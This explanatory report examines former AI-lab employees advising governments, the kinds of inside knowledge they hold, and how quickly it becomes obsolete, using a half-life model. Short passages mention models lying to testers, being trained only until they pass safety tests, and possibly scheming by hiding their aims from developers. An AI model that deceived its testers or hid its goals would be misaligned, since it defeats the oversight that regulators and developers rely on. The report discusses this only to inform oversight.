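# Former AI Lab Employees as Government Advisers: How Long Their Knowledge Lasts and Whom They Represent

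## Former lab staff in government: the roles and the people

Governments that want to understand the most advanced AI systems often turn to people who used to work at the companies building them. Some of these people join the civil service and test models. Others advise a prime minister, testify once before a legislature, or work for a nonprofit whose staff talk to officials. The value of their inside knowledge depends on how long it stays true and useful as the companies change how they build models, and on whether former employees resemble those who stayed.

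A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In this report, a leaver is a former employee of a frontier lab, whatever the reason for leaving. In pretraining, a lab adjusts a model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, the lab has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, which covers everything a lab does after pretraining to shape how a model behaves. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, the tests the lab ran and the safeguards it added.

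The distinction between training practices and capabilities is important later in this report. Training practices are how a lab builds a model, including the data, pretraining and reinforcement learning. Capabilities are what the model can do, as shown by tests or use. System cards cover capabilities at length but give little detail on training practices, so an official who wants to know about them has to ask someone who was at the lab.

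### Why officials look to leavers

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), quoted him in its first progress report and said this could not be allowed to stay true. His claim was close to true at the time, as the responsible department employed one AI researcher when the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called.

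Governments want to check what the companies claim, as well as get general advice. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier models roughly as the United States certifies aircraft, and it shows what checking might involve. A firm would come to the regulator before training began, with details of the model, a timeline and an estimate of how its capabilities would grow. During training the two sides would draw up a list of requirements, and the firm would plan experiments to meet each one. Afterwards the firm would run the experiments and the regulator would verify the results. At nearly every step the firm would make the first proposal, and the regulator would have to know enough to object to it. The United States has no such licensing regime and relies on voluntary agreements, but government testers need the same kind of knowledge to assess what a lab submits voluntarily.

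Pay is the plainest obstacle to hiring people who could object. Computer Weekly reported that the Taskforce described persuading leading researchers to join government as its hardest challenge, because pay in the field had ballooned and the labs also offered prestige and the chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," the Taskforce wrote in its second progress report. That pitch worked rather well. Hogarth (2023) wrote that the Taskforce tripled the capacity of its research team in the seven weeks between the two reports, giving it a combined 150 years of frontier research experience, though that total doesn't show how recent anyone's experience was. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. So in Britain, slow hiring is a weaker explanation than low pay.

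In the United States both seem to apply. The Commerce Department's testing unit, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), runs on $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In 2024, *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a single leading model at over $100 million, so the unit's yearly budget would have covered less than a tenth of one training run. A government that does not hire former lab staff gets its advice from other people. Donald Trump's first two AI advisers in his second term, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were venture capitalists whose expertise, the Associated Press observed, was in technology investing rather than the technical evaluation of AI models.

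### Four roles, and what each requires

"Former lab employee advising government" covers at least four different jobs, and they call for different knowledge.

Officials who test models, or who head the body that tests them, need the most lab knowledge. They have to know how a test can miss a skill the model has, what a lab could have done to the model beforehand, and what access to ask for. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own), told the Associated Press that older tests of a flight-booking agent checked only whether it booked the right flight, so an agent could pass after making a huge mistake on the way. A tester has to ask for the whole record of steps, and someone who has built such tests inside a lab is more likely to know that. The job also renews some of this knowledge as it goes out of date, because labs give testers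 their new models. The head of a testing body can know less, provided that the staff know the rest and the head can tell which of them to believe.

An appointed adviser needs broad knowledge. Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, became the British prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with work on national security and economic growth, and the AI minister's tribute in the same announcement adds a deal on AI with Ukraine and the siting of "AI Growth Zones" across the country. Hardly any of this work depends on knowing how OpenAI ran its reinforcement learning in 2023. A sense of which claims from lab executives are plausible, and whom to call to check them, is more useful. Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025) reports that Leung was OpenAI's governance lead.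 She did not come from model training, so the phrase "former OpenAI employee" may overstate what she knows about training practices.

Witnesses at a hearing need direct, detailed knowledge of one place at one time. On 5 October 2026, recently departed employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the New York City Council about the culture inside those firms, KSAT reported. The Council was considering rules that would make companies disclose information about AI tools, require third-party approval of AI systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of the fines when a company breaks the law. Someone who saw what a lab wrote down and what it kept to itself can help legislators judge a disclosure bill. Witnesses don't need to know what the lab is doing this month, though legislators may well assume they do. They also have no later chance to correct themselves, while an official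 can return the next week with a better answer.

Some former lab staff hold no public office but act as informal sources or work for nonprofits that brief agencies. Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's xAI, led the company's post-training tooling and the research infrastructure for its Grok models. In June 2026 he became president of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) also announced a Washington offshoot, the Frontier Security Institute, to serve as a "translation layer" between AI developers and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. That role requires knowing the engineering well enough to explain it simply and correctly, but Kim does not run the institute. Its executive director is a 23-year Navy veteran, and its chief operating officer once served as acting Commerce Secretary.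 Whatever Kim knows about training Grok would therefore probably reach an agency second-hand, through people who know the agencies better than the models. Unlike a government tester, a nonprofit also has no standing arrangement with the labs to keep its knowledge current, unless it negotiates one.

### Who left when

The table gives the date each person left a lab, the date of their public role, and the gap between the two in calendar months. Kim's post is not in government, but he is included for comparison.

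| Person | Lab | Left | Role | Role began | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | January 2021 | Advisory board, UK Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 | about 32 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | January 2021 | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | about 39 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | 2023 | Joined the UK Taskforce, later its successor's chief technology officer | October 2023 | probably 2 or fewer |
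| Jade Leung | OpenAI | 2023 | Prime minister's AI adviser | August 2025 | at least 22 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | unconfirmed | Research director, UK AISI | early 2024 | unconfirmed |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | by April 2026 | Director, CAISI (now CAISSI) | April 2026 | unconfirmed, probably short |
| Devin Kim | xAI | by June 2026 | President, Center for AI Safety | June 2026 | unconfirmed |
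| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Witness, New York City Council | October 2026 | about 1 |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | unconfirmed | Witness, New York City Council | October 2026 | unconfirmed |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | April 2024 | Witness, New York City Council | October 2026 | about 30 |

Some of these dates are less certain than others. Markson gives only the year 2023 for Leung's move and says she left OpenAI to become the institute's chief technology officer. The AI Safety Institute says she joined in October 2023 and took that title later. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed her in its second progress report, dated 30 October, among the recruits of the previous seven weeks and described her as joining from OpenAI, so she probably moved almost directly. The AI Safety Institute announced Irving's appointment in a passage about people who had chosen to leave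 industry for government, which suggests, but does not establish, that his gap was also short.

Burns's case is odder. MeriTalk found on his LinkedIn profile that he had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, so he probably had no long break before April 2026. Accounts differ on whether he ever actually ran the centre. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), summarising the Washington Post, says he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday over his time at Anthropic. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) cites sources who said he was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department chose someone else. Either way, the one recent attempt to put a former lab employee in charge of the American testing body lasted only days, too short to show whether fresh lab knowledge helps a person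 run it.

The month given for Coxon's departure comes from NDTV, which reported his resignation in September 2026. The departure dates for Christiano and Kokotajlo are the commonly reported ones and are less well documented than Leung's.

Even with incomplete data, the gaps vary widely. Coxon spoke about a month after leaving, Kokotajlo testified two and a half years after, and Christiano took up his American post more than three years after. Christiano had the longest gap but was surely not the worst-informed of the three. He spent it running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists him as the center's head when he joined the British advisory board. For the 22 months before she was appointed adviser, Leung worked at an institute that tests new models, some of them before release.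 Kokotajlo went into forecasting, which relies much more on public information.

The more useful measure is therefore the time since a person last worked closely with frontier models, at a lab or anywhere else. For Coxon, this is the same as the gap in the table. For Christiano and Leung, the two differ by years, at least for knowledge of capabilities. Testing a finished model from outside does much less to refresh someone's knowledge of training practices, so the table's crude gap may be about right for that subject.

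### UK AISI and CAISSI in late 2026

The British body has been more stable. It began in 2023 as a taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute later that year, and is now the AI Security Institute. In autumn 2025 its founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved up to a broader AI post in government, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-time government adviser, became director, with the civil servant Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, which fits the Associated Press's estimate that CAISSI has about one-eighth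 as much.

UK AISI still publishes, and on 30 November 2026 it released a letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its statement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The institute's weak point is its access to models, which depends on voluntary agreements with foreign companies. In September it said that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

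The Biden administration set up CAISSI as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, shifting the emphasis from safety to innovation, as Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* described. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026. After Burns, the Commerce Department appointed Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official who had spent nearly four years at the research nonprofit MITRE. He resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Arvind Raman, head of the parent agency, would be acting director and that Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the post was still vacant, and two former officials told Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

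CAISI has also stopped publishing model evaluations. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), administration officials told the centre to halt publication in June 2026, after more than 40 evaluations, while companies continued to submit models for review. The Standing is a compiled news log and a weak source for the order itself. Associated Press confirms that publication stopped and reports that Congress began asking about it in August. In the same month as the reported order, Republican senator Budd (2026) praised the centre's research as a help to American model developers.

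No former lab employee now runs either body day to day. Raman was an engineering dean, de Zoete founded a company that helped households with their bills, and Burnikell has spent the past decade in government departments. Leung gave up her two full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became UK AISI's vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She had left OpenAI about three years earlier.

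## What a departing employee knows

Leung left OpenAI three years ago, which matters a good deal if an official wants to know what the company's newest model can do, but much less if the question is how a lab's leadership behaves when a safety test gives an awkward result. Inside knowledge comes in several kinds, and employees differ greatly in how much of each they have. A government should therefore work out which kind it needs before it consults a former employee.

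### Five kinds of knowledge

When people talk about what a departing employee knows, they usually mean what the lab's models can currently do. Staff use those models before the public does, so they may know that a model can break into computer systems without human help while outsiders are still guessing. An official who has to protect hospital networks would want to know whether any lab has such a model yet and how good it is.

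Knowledge of algorithms and architecture covers how a lab uses data and computing power to train a model, and how the model is structured. Officials who restrict exports of AI chips need some of this knowledge to estimate how many chips a foreign rival would need to match today's best model. If a lab has found a way to train an equally good model with a third of the chips, the same export limit holds the rival back much less.

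Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Knowing about it includes knowing what staff do when the model still misbehaves. If tests catch a model lying to the people testing it, a regulator would ask whether the lab found the cause or just trained the model until it passed that test, since the published pass rate could be the same in both cases.

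A departing employee also knows how the organisation makes decisions and whom to trust inside it. They know, for example, who could delay a launch because of a worrying test result, and whether that person has ever done so. The former employees who told the New York City Council about the culture at their firms were offering this sort of knowledge.

Tacit research skill is know-how that people gain by doing the work and find hard to write down. A government tester who reads that a model scored 10% on a set of dangerous biology tasks has to decide whether the model can't do them or the lab did a poor job of getting it to do them. Someone who has run many such tests will have a feel for which it is.

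The labs also hold records that no departing employee could fully remember. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) list logs of how users interact with models, safety incident reports, the data and algorithms that shape a model's behaviour, and internal test results. Only the companies can see these records, which they think makes it nearly impossible for outsiders to verify safety claims. A former employee might remember, for example, that incidents jumped after a particular release. That memory is a good lead for an official who can demand the records, but without them it is rather weak evidence. Confidentiality agreements also limit what a former employee may say.

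### Which kind matters most

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris ranked most of these kinds of knowledge by how much the insider's advantage matters, putting safety training first, capabilities second, and algorithms and architecture last. He works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and talks to lab researchers all the time but isn't one himself. He guessed that joining a lab would tell him about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future.

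He put safety training first because outsiders see so little of it. Employees know which alignment failures (cases where a model pursues something its developers did not intend) tend to come up, how staff deal with them, and how the company prevents misuse. His main example is character training, which gives a model a stable personality and set of values. Very little is public about how frontier labs do it. He thinks the way they combine it with reinforcement learning for capabilities could matter a lot for judging whether a model might scheme, meaning hide its real aims from its developers. He also includes knowledge of the organisation in this category. It isn't exactly secret, but outsiders have trouble finding out how people react to evidence of misalignment, and the answer may differ between companies.

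Shlegeris knows some employees whose views on the risk of misalignment changed moderately after they saw how their company trains models. Others told him it didn't change their views much.

Insiders used to know about new capabilities long before the public did. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten. Shlegeris thinks competition has since pushed the labs to release models soon after they finish testing them. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, it published test results a month after its staff began using the model. Insiders can also misjudge models. ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it, and some employees of American labs did not expect the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 to be so good.

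He gives two reasons for putting algorithms last. First, the labs don't have many secrets. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and study, are not far behind the best closed ones despite being trained with less computing power and worse data, and people can learn a lot from them about methods such as reinforcement learning. Second, a secret might have little to do with safety. As far as he can tell, no publicly known change in architecture since GPT-1 is important for understanding alignment.

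He allows three exceptions:

- Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to split a computing budget between a bigger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. Outsiders could have used them to predict progress.
- OpenAI's staff probably learned well before others that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not bring massive gains.
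- OpenAI was secretive at first about using reinforcement learning to improve a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Shlegeris has heard that the company wrongly assumed its rivals already knew.

The ranking is one well-placed outsider's judgment, and some parts are less certain than others. He concedes in a footnote that open-weight developers probably trained their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones, so a small gap in performance may hide a larger gap in methods. He also wishes he knew more about how labs train reasoning models, because training a model's final answers may indirectly change what it writes in its chain of thought. This question concerns both algorithms and safety, so even the category he ranks least important includes something he wants to know.

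Shlegeris based his ranking on what would help him, as a safety researcher, make AI go well. An official setting chip export limits would probably rank algorithms higher, and he grants that some changes in architecture are mildly important for forecasting the economics of AI. An official preparing for cyberattacks would care most about capabilities, since even a month's warning of them has value. The ranking seems about right for a regulator checking a lab's safety claims, whose position is closest to his.

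One reader who commented on the essay argued that reading everything inside a lab would still teach less than working there, because employees can run their own experiments or question the people who ran them. The commenter compared this to the distinction in reinforcement learning between learning from one's own attempts ("on policy") and learning from a record of someone else's ("off policy"). If this is right, Shlegeris has underestimated what an employee gains, since he deliberately considered only information. In that case, one former employee could also be much more useful to a government than another who had read the same internal documents.

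The same commenter added that working at a lab can make some things harder to understand. Employees who feel sure their company has the secret to some capability may disregard outside research on it, much as established firms have dismissed start-ups they knew about. An adviser with this habit would unintentionally mislead an official while sounding well informed.

Another reader disputed the claim about open-weight models, arguing that they do well on coding and agent tasks because their developers concentrate on those, and that they lag much further behind elsewhere. The commenter also thought that test questions leaking into the training data might inflate their scores, but admitted that this belief rested partly on a paper several years old. The objection weakens Shlegeris's evidence more than his conclusion, since the commenter agreed that the labs have few secret methods and attributed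 their lead mostly to computing power.

Someone else thought character training was already fairly open, because OpenAI writes about its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave) and Anthropic has published on its models' personas and worked on an open implementation. This correction is fair but limited. A regulator can learn from a published specification what a lab wants, but a former employee from the right team can also say how often the training fell short of it and how the lab responded.

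### What one employee can't see

Labs divide information internally, so nobody learns everything about a company by working there. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like himself and the chief executive. He already knows a lot for an outsider, because he reads what labs publish, hears rumours and has friends on the inside. An official knows less to begin with and would learn more from the same former employee, although much of it would be things Shlegeris already knew. The divisions may also get stricter. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to work at a frontier lab, predicts that labs will reserve key information for senior researchers and tighten access as the stakes rise.

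"More than half" can only be an average across subjects. A researcher might spend three years on pretraining and then leave to advise a ministry, which asks her whether the lab properly tested its latest model's ability to help with biological weapons. She can say whether the lab removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data, which is relevant to the answer. She probably knows when pretraining finished, and so roughly how long the testers had. She may have read the internal summary of the test results.

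She likely doesn't know how hard the testers tried to draw the skill out of the model, whether they tested the released version or an earlier one, or which results they argued about. On these points she has only what a colleague told her over lunch. The risk is that the ministry, knowing she was a researcher at a frontier lab, will give that conversation as much weight as her three years of work. She may help the ministry most on safety testing by naming someone who did it.

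Her view of other companies would be patchier still. Shlegeris notes that employees mostly learn news of rivals when everyone else does, though some labs track rumours about competitors well, and he often gets good gossip about one company from friends at another. Criticism from a rival's staff can be informative or wrong, as it has been at America's two nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies them, told Washington Monthly that his best source on the faults of a big Livermore project was people at Los Alamos. But Livermore's scientists wrongly concluded that a Los Alamos warhead was unsafe when they reviewed it at the end of the Cold War. An official who hears a former employee criticise another lab should consider both her expertise and her possible motive to find faults.

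### Know-how that people can't write down

The usual description of tacit knowledge, "things that we know but cannot tell", comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and can ride perfectly well with a mistaken theory about it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, found the same in medicine, where students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but cannot use the list until they have practised applying it at the bedside under a teacher.

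Much unwritten workplace knowledge is more ordinary than the kind Polanyi described. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on sharing knowledge inside organisations, gives as examples the reasons behind design decisions, the memory of past failures and informal rules of thumb. Employees often don't share these because they are busy, don't know who would benefit, or are never prompted to. A government can get this kind of knowledge by asking. A former employee can spend an afternoon explaining why the lab gave up on a safety method, and an official can write the explanation down. Polanyi's kind stays with the person, so a government can get it only by employing them or having them work alongside its own staff.

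The most detailed evidence on how much tacit knowledge matters in a secret, technical field comes from nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design work stopped for long enough, later designers would have to do something like reinventing the weapons. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories about the design process, but not its secret details. The designers used programs of up to a million lines of code, but said that these left out major pieces of physics and that it took judgment to know which results to trust. In the book version of the study, MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, one designer describes trying to write a classified textbook of the craft and failing because it was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned beside senior colleagues and needed about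 five years to become useful.

Britain's attempt to copy an American atomic bomb after the war is the closest parallel to a group of employees leaving a lab. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, spread across its divisions. They left their written records behind and helped to compile a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly, but their practical knowledge was patchy because they had not worked on every part of the project. The copy took five years, longer than the original. Some of the delay had other causes, including a shortage of resources for producing the nuclear material, so the project's length alone is weak evidence of missing knowledge. The gaps in the scientists' practical knowledge are stronger evidence, and a single adviser will have larger gaps than more than twenty colleagues pooling their memories.

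The interviews also need some discounting, because many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing and it suited them to say that no computer could replace their judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this problem and answer that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists, who had reason to defend their programs, did not claim that the programs were enough on their own.

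Officials seldom want to build a frontier model, though. They usually need to know whether something a lab reports should worry anyone. The weapons designers made similar judgments. When a part was scratched during manufacture, the factory sent a written report to the laboratory, and a designer decided whether the scratch mattered. In the late 1980s, designers handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each weapon system. A former lab employee reading a lab's incident report for a government would be doing similar work, except that the factories, unlike the lab, had no obvious reason to play down the problem.

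Some parts of lab work probably depend on know-how to a similar degree. Large training runs, like nuclear tests, are too expensive to repeat freely, so researchers have to judge from small experiments what will happen at full scale. Testing models may also depend on know-how. *tl;dr* (2024), a paper on software engineering, cites research showing that personal experience matters in writing tests and finding faults in ordinary software. A language model is harder to test than most software, because a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer.

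The comparison with bomb-making is weaker for algorithms. Bomb parts varied from batch to batch and depended on the machinists' skill, whereas training code can be copied exactly and anyone with enough computers can use a published method. All three secrets that Shlegeris lists are now largely public. Researchers moving between labs may explain some of that, but it would still be surprising if most algorithmic know-how could spread only from person to person. Safety training probably falls in between, because a lab can write down its procedure more easily than how its staff tell a model that has improved from one that has learned to pass the test.

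Some valuable knowledge takes no skill to pass on. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that Britain's successful nuclear test in 1952 helped to convince France that a bomb was within reach of a country that wasn't a superpower. People who know that something can be done know where to put their effort, even if they have no idea how to do it. A departing employee can tell an official in one sentence that a method works, or that a lab spent a year on it and gave up.

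Research skill also depends on a researcher's colleagues and equipment. The weapons designers' judgment was partly collective, since younger designers took their results to senior ones and no design went into production without intensive review. The career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company* lists stronger models, more computing power, better infrastructure for experiments and stronger collaborators among the advantages of working at a lab. A former employee who joins a testing body such as UK AISI at least has colleagues again, while one who advises a minister alone has none to point out mistakes.

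## How fast the knowledge goes out of date

A former employee's knowledge can lose its value even if they forget nothing. The lab may change what it does, making their account of it untrue (obsolescence), or the account may stay true but become known to others, so that an official could find it in a published paper (diffusion).

The same knowledge can diffuse and later become obsolete. In early 2023, an OpenAI employee who had used GPT-4 knew how good the company's best model was, but very few outsiders did. That knowledge diffused when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March and outsiders could try it themselves. It became obsolete later, when OpenAI built a better model. Early knowledge of the Chinchilla scaling laws lost its value almost entirely through diffusion, because publication made the laws widely known without making them less true.

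Outdated knowledge can do more harm than knowledge that has since become public. An official who hears something already public from a former employee loses a little time, but outdated information may send a regulator looking for a practice the lab has dropped. Labs have no reason to tell former staff when they change their methods, so former employees will probably describe old practices as confidently as current ones.

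Facts also reach some groups long before others. One reader who commented on Buck Shlegeris's essay about inside information had the impression that labs have kept many trade secrets from outside researchers, and that far more information passes between labs than from labs to the developers of open-weight models. If so, a method could be common knowledge at three companies and still unknown to every official in London or Washington. The reader found this puzzling, because open-weight models are supposed to be only a little behind. Perhaps their developers learned more than Shlegeris implies by training on the outputs of stronger models, or perhaps the secrets don't matter much. In any case, a fact has spread far enough to help a government only once it reaches someone the government can ask.

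### A half-life for each kind of knowledge

A simple model keeps the two losses apart. Suppose a leaver takes away a large number of facts of one kind, and that every month each fact has the same chance of ceasing to be true. The share still true after $t$ months is then

$$2^{-t/h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the half-life of that kind of knowledge, the number of months after which half of it is no longer true. The leaver's advantage over an outsider is that share multiplied by the part of it that is not yet public. If $p_i$ is the proportion of the still-true facts that have become public, the advantage is

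$$2^{-t/h_i} \times (1 - p_i)$$

The first term covers obsolescence and the second covers diffusion.

The table applies the first term to three kinds of knowledge. The half-lives are assumptions chosen to illustrate the model, not measurements.

| Kind of knowledge | Assumed half-life | Still true after 1 month | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 3 months | 79% | 25% | 2% | 0.1% |
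| Training recipes | 6 months | 89% | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| Organisational habits | 24 months | 97% | 84% | 59% | 42% |

After 18 months, about 13% of a former employee's knowledge of training recipes is still current, because three half-lives have passed. Knowledge of capabilities has been through six half-lives, which leaves about 2%. Knowledge of organisational habits has been through only three quarters of one half-life, which leaves about 59%.

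The columns for 1 and 30 months correspond to the gaps for Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who were witnesses at the same New York City Council hearing. The hearing was largely about the culture inside the labs, which is the kind of knowledge that lasts longest in the model. The assumed figures for it are 97% for Coxon and 42% for Kokotajlo, so both could plausibly have had something current to say. If the Council had asked about the labs' latest AI models, the figures would have been 79% and practically zero.

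Diffusion reduces the leaver's advantage further. Suppose, again using invented proportions, that after 18 months 95% of the still-true facts about capabilities have become public, along with half of those about training recipes and a fifth of those about organisational habits. The leaver's advantage falls to less than 0.1% for capabilities, about 6% for training recipes and about 48% for organisational habits. Obsolescence causes most of the loss for training recipes, while for capabilities either process alone would have removed nearly all of the advantage.

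Given the 13% figure, if a leaver can't tell which training facts have gone stale, an official should give any one of them about a one-in-eight chance of still being true. A leaver who says "this is how they do it" would be wrong seven times out of eight, while one who says "this is how we did it when I left" would be right every time. The official could then ask the lab whether it has changed the practice and why, so it is worth asking when a claim dates from if the leaver doesn't say.

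Doubling the half-life of capabilities to 6 months would still leave only 13% true at 18 months. Training recipes are more sensitive to the assumptions, because doubling their half-life to 12 months would leave 35%. Halving the half-life of organisational habits to 12 months would also leave 35%. The ranking of the second and third rows therefore rests on a judgment that labs change their training recipes faster than their organisational habits, which seems likely but is hard to prove.

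Many facts also go out of date together, which the model doesn't account for. A lab that rebuilds its reinforcement learning system makes a whole team's knowledge obsolete in a few weeks, and replacing the person who decides on launches may do the same to two years of observations about those decisions. Facts differ in importance too. Even if 87% of what a former employee knew about training is out of date, the remainder may include the one fact that a regulator needs.

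### The crystal-ball estimate

The model describes how an advantage shrinks, but not how large it was to begin with. An information lead is the number of months an insider is ahead of a given outsider. Shlegeris devised a test for estimating it.

He imagined two ways of learning more. In one, a crystal ball shows him all the information he would have *n* months from now, including rumours. In the other, he takes a job at a frontier lab and sees the private information that an employee normally sees. He then asked how large *n* would have to be for the two to teach him equally useful information for making AI go well. His median guess was 2.5 months. He left out the job's other benefits, such as using the newest models to speed up research.

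The estimate is Shlegeris's guess, and he says he is "not very sure" of it. He reports that the lab staff he has asked gave a similar median, but he asked them informally and would like someone to do a proper survey. Their agreement is some evidence for the estimate, since they have seen the labs from the inside and he hasn't, but people who chose to talk to him about this may share his outlook.

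Shlegeris, the outsider in the comparison, is also unusually well informed. Some lab researchers tell him what their employers would be happy for him to know, and others occasionally let slip what look like important commercial secrets. An official who relies on published reports is much further behind. For illustration, if that official is four months behind Shlegeris and the two gaps simply add up, a lab employee would be about six and a half months ahead of the official. This suggests that an official could close a good part of the gap by talking to a well-connected outsider who has never worked at a lab.

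The 2.5-month estimate compares the value of the crystal ball's information with the job's, so it isn't an expiry date for a leaver's knowledge. The crystal ball would tell Shlegeris news about every company, all of which he was going to hear anyway, while the job would tell him about only one company but include things he was never going to hear. He describes inside information as what he gets "later or never". Outsiders probably learn the "later" information within months, but the rest stays with the leaver until it becomes obsolete. Safety training, which Shlegeris ranks as the most important kind of inside information, seems to include a lot that outsiders never learn.

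Employees also renew their knowledge every day until they leave. The estimate measures the benefit of having the job, so it is weak evidence about someone who had the job two years ago.

Some leads may be far longer than 2.5 months. The reader who was puzzled about trade secrets also pointed out that people inside a lab think about and work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. Many such ideas fail, and labs neglect others that turn out to be important, but the reader still found the ideas being explored inside labs a better guide than Twitter posts. A former employee who knows what a lab was exploring in 2024 might have a fair idea of what it released in 2026. The official would need to ask about this separately, because former employees asked what the lab does now will leave out what it was only considering.

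How much someone misses in a month also depends on how fast AI is progressing. Shlegeris notes that if progress sped up sharply, two months of news would contain much more than it does today, and being two months behind could make much of a researcher's work irrelevant. A lead that stayed at 2.5 months would then matter more each year.

### How long labs have kept models to themselves

Shlegeris cites delays of about seven months for GPT-4, ten for o1 and one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but they don't all measure the same thing.

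The count for GPT-4 runs from the end of pretraining to release. During those months, staff could see that the model was more intelligent than most people would have expected, and he says he would have liked to know that. But the model had not yet been post-trained in the first month, so what staff knew then was incomplete.

For o1, he counts from Q*, an OpenAI project that existed by November 2023, to o1's release in September 2024. That gap of ten months is a minimum, because the project may be older. Nobody could be certain at the starting point how well the finished model would do.

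For Mythos Preview, the month is counted to the date Anthropic published test results, because the company did not plan to release the model. Outsiders could see the scores but could not test the model themselves, so insiders still knew more about whatever the published tests missed.

The lead's apparent collapse across the three figures (seven, ten and one) is partly due to a difference in measurement. The Mythos count ends when results were published, while the others end at release. If it ended at release, the Mythos count would have no end date.

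Shlegeris does think the lead on capabilities has shrunk, and he expected competition to shorten delays further in the near term.

He also described how the trend could reverse. If one company's AI systems sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, it would have less need to release its best models and might use them mainly in-house. The gap between its public and internal models would then widen. Less gossip might get out, and the public might hear about important decisions only after they had become irreversible. He worries that companies may be most secretive when information matters most.

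Outsiders may learn less from a new AI product than from an earlier, simpler one, even if they can use it on the day of release. Labs increasingly sell finished applications, such as coding assistants and agents that do research or use a browser, because these earn higher margins than plain access to a model. Users of these applications often can't tell what the underlying model is doing.

### Whether withheld models have lengthened the lead

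The lead has probably grown since May 2026 for the most restricted models. UK AISI's testers normally see new models early, but they had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September, so they were no more able than the public to examine it. An Anthropic employee would know more than they did about Mythos 5.1 for as long as the restriction lasted.

CAISSI's halt to publication has a similar effect, because published evaluations are one way outsiders learn about AI capabilities. The centre's own staff stay informed, while everyone else, including officials in other departments and countries, falls further behind.

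However, UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October, according to the British AI minister. So the lead may have lengthened for some models and some governments and stayed much the same for others. An average would also obscure the most important cases, because officials most need to understand the models a lab holds back for safety reasons.

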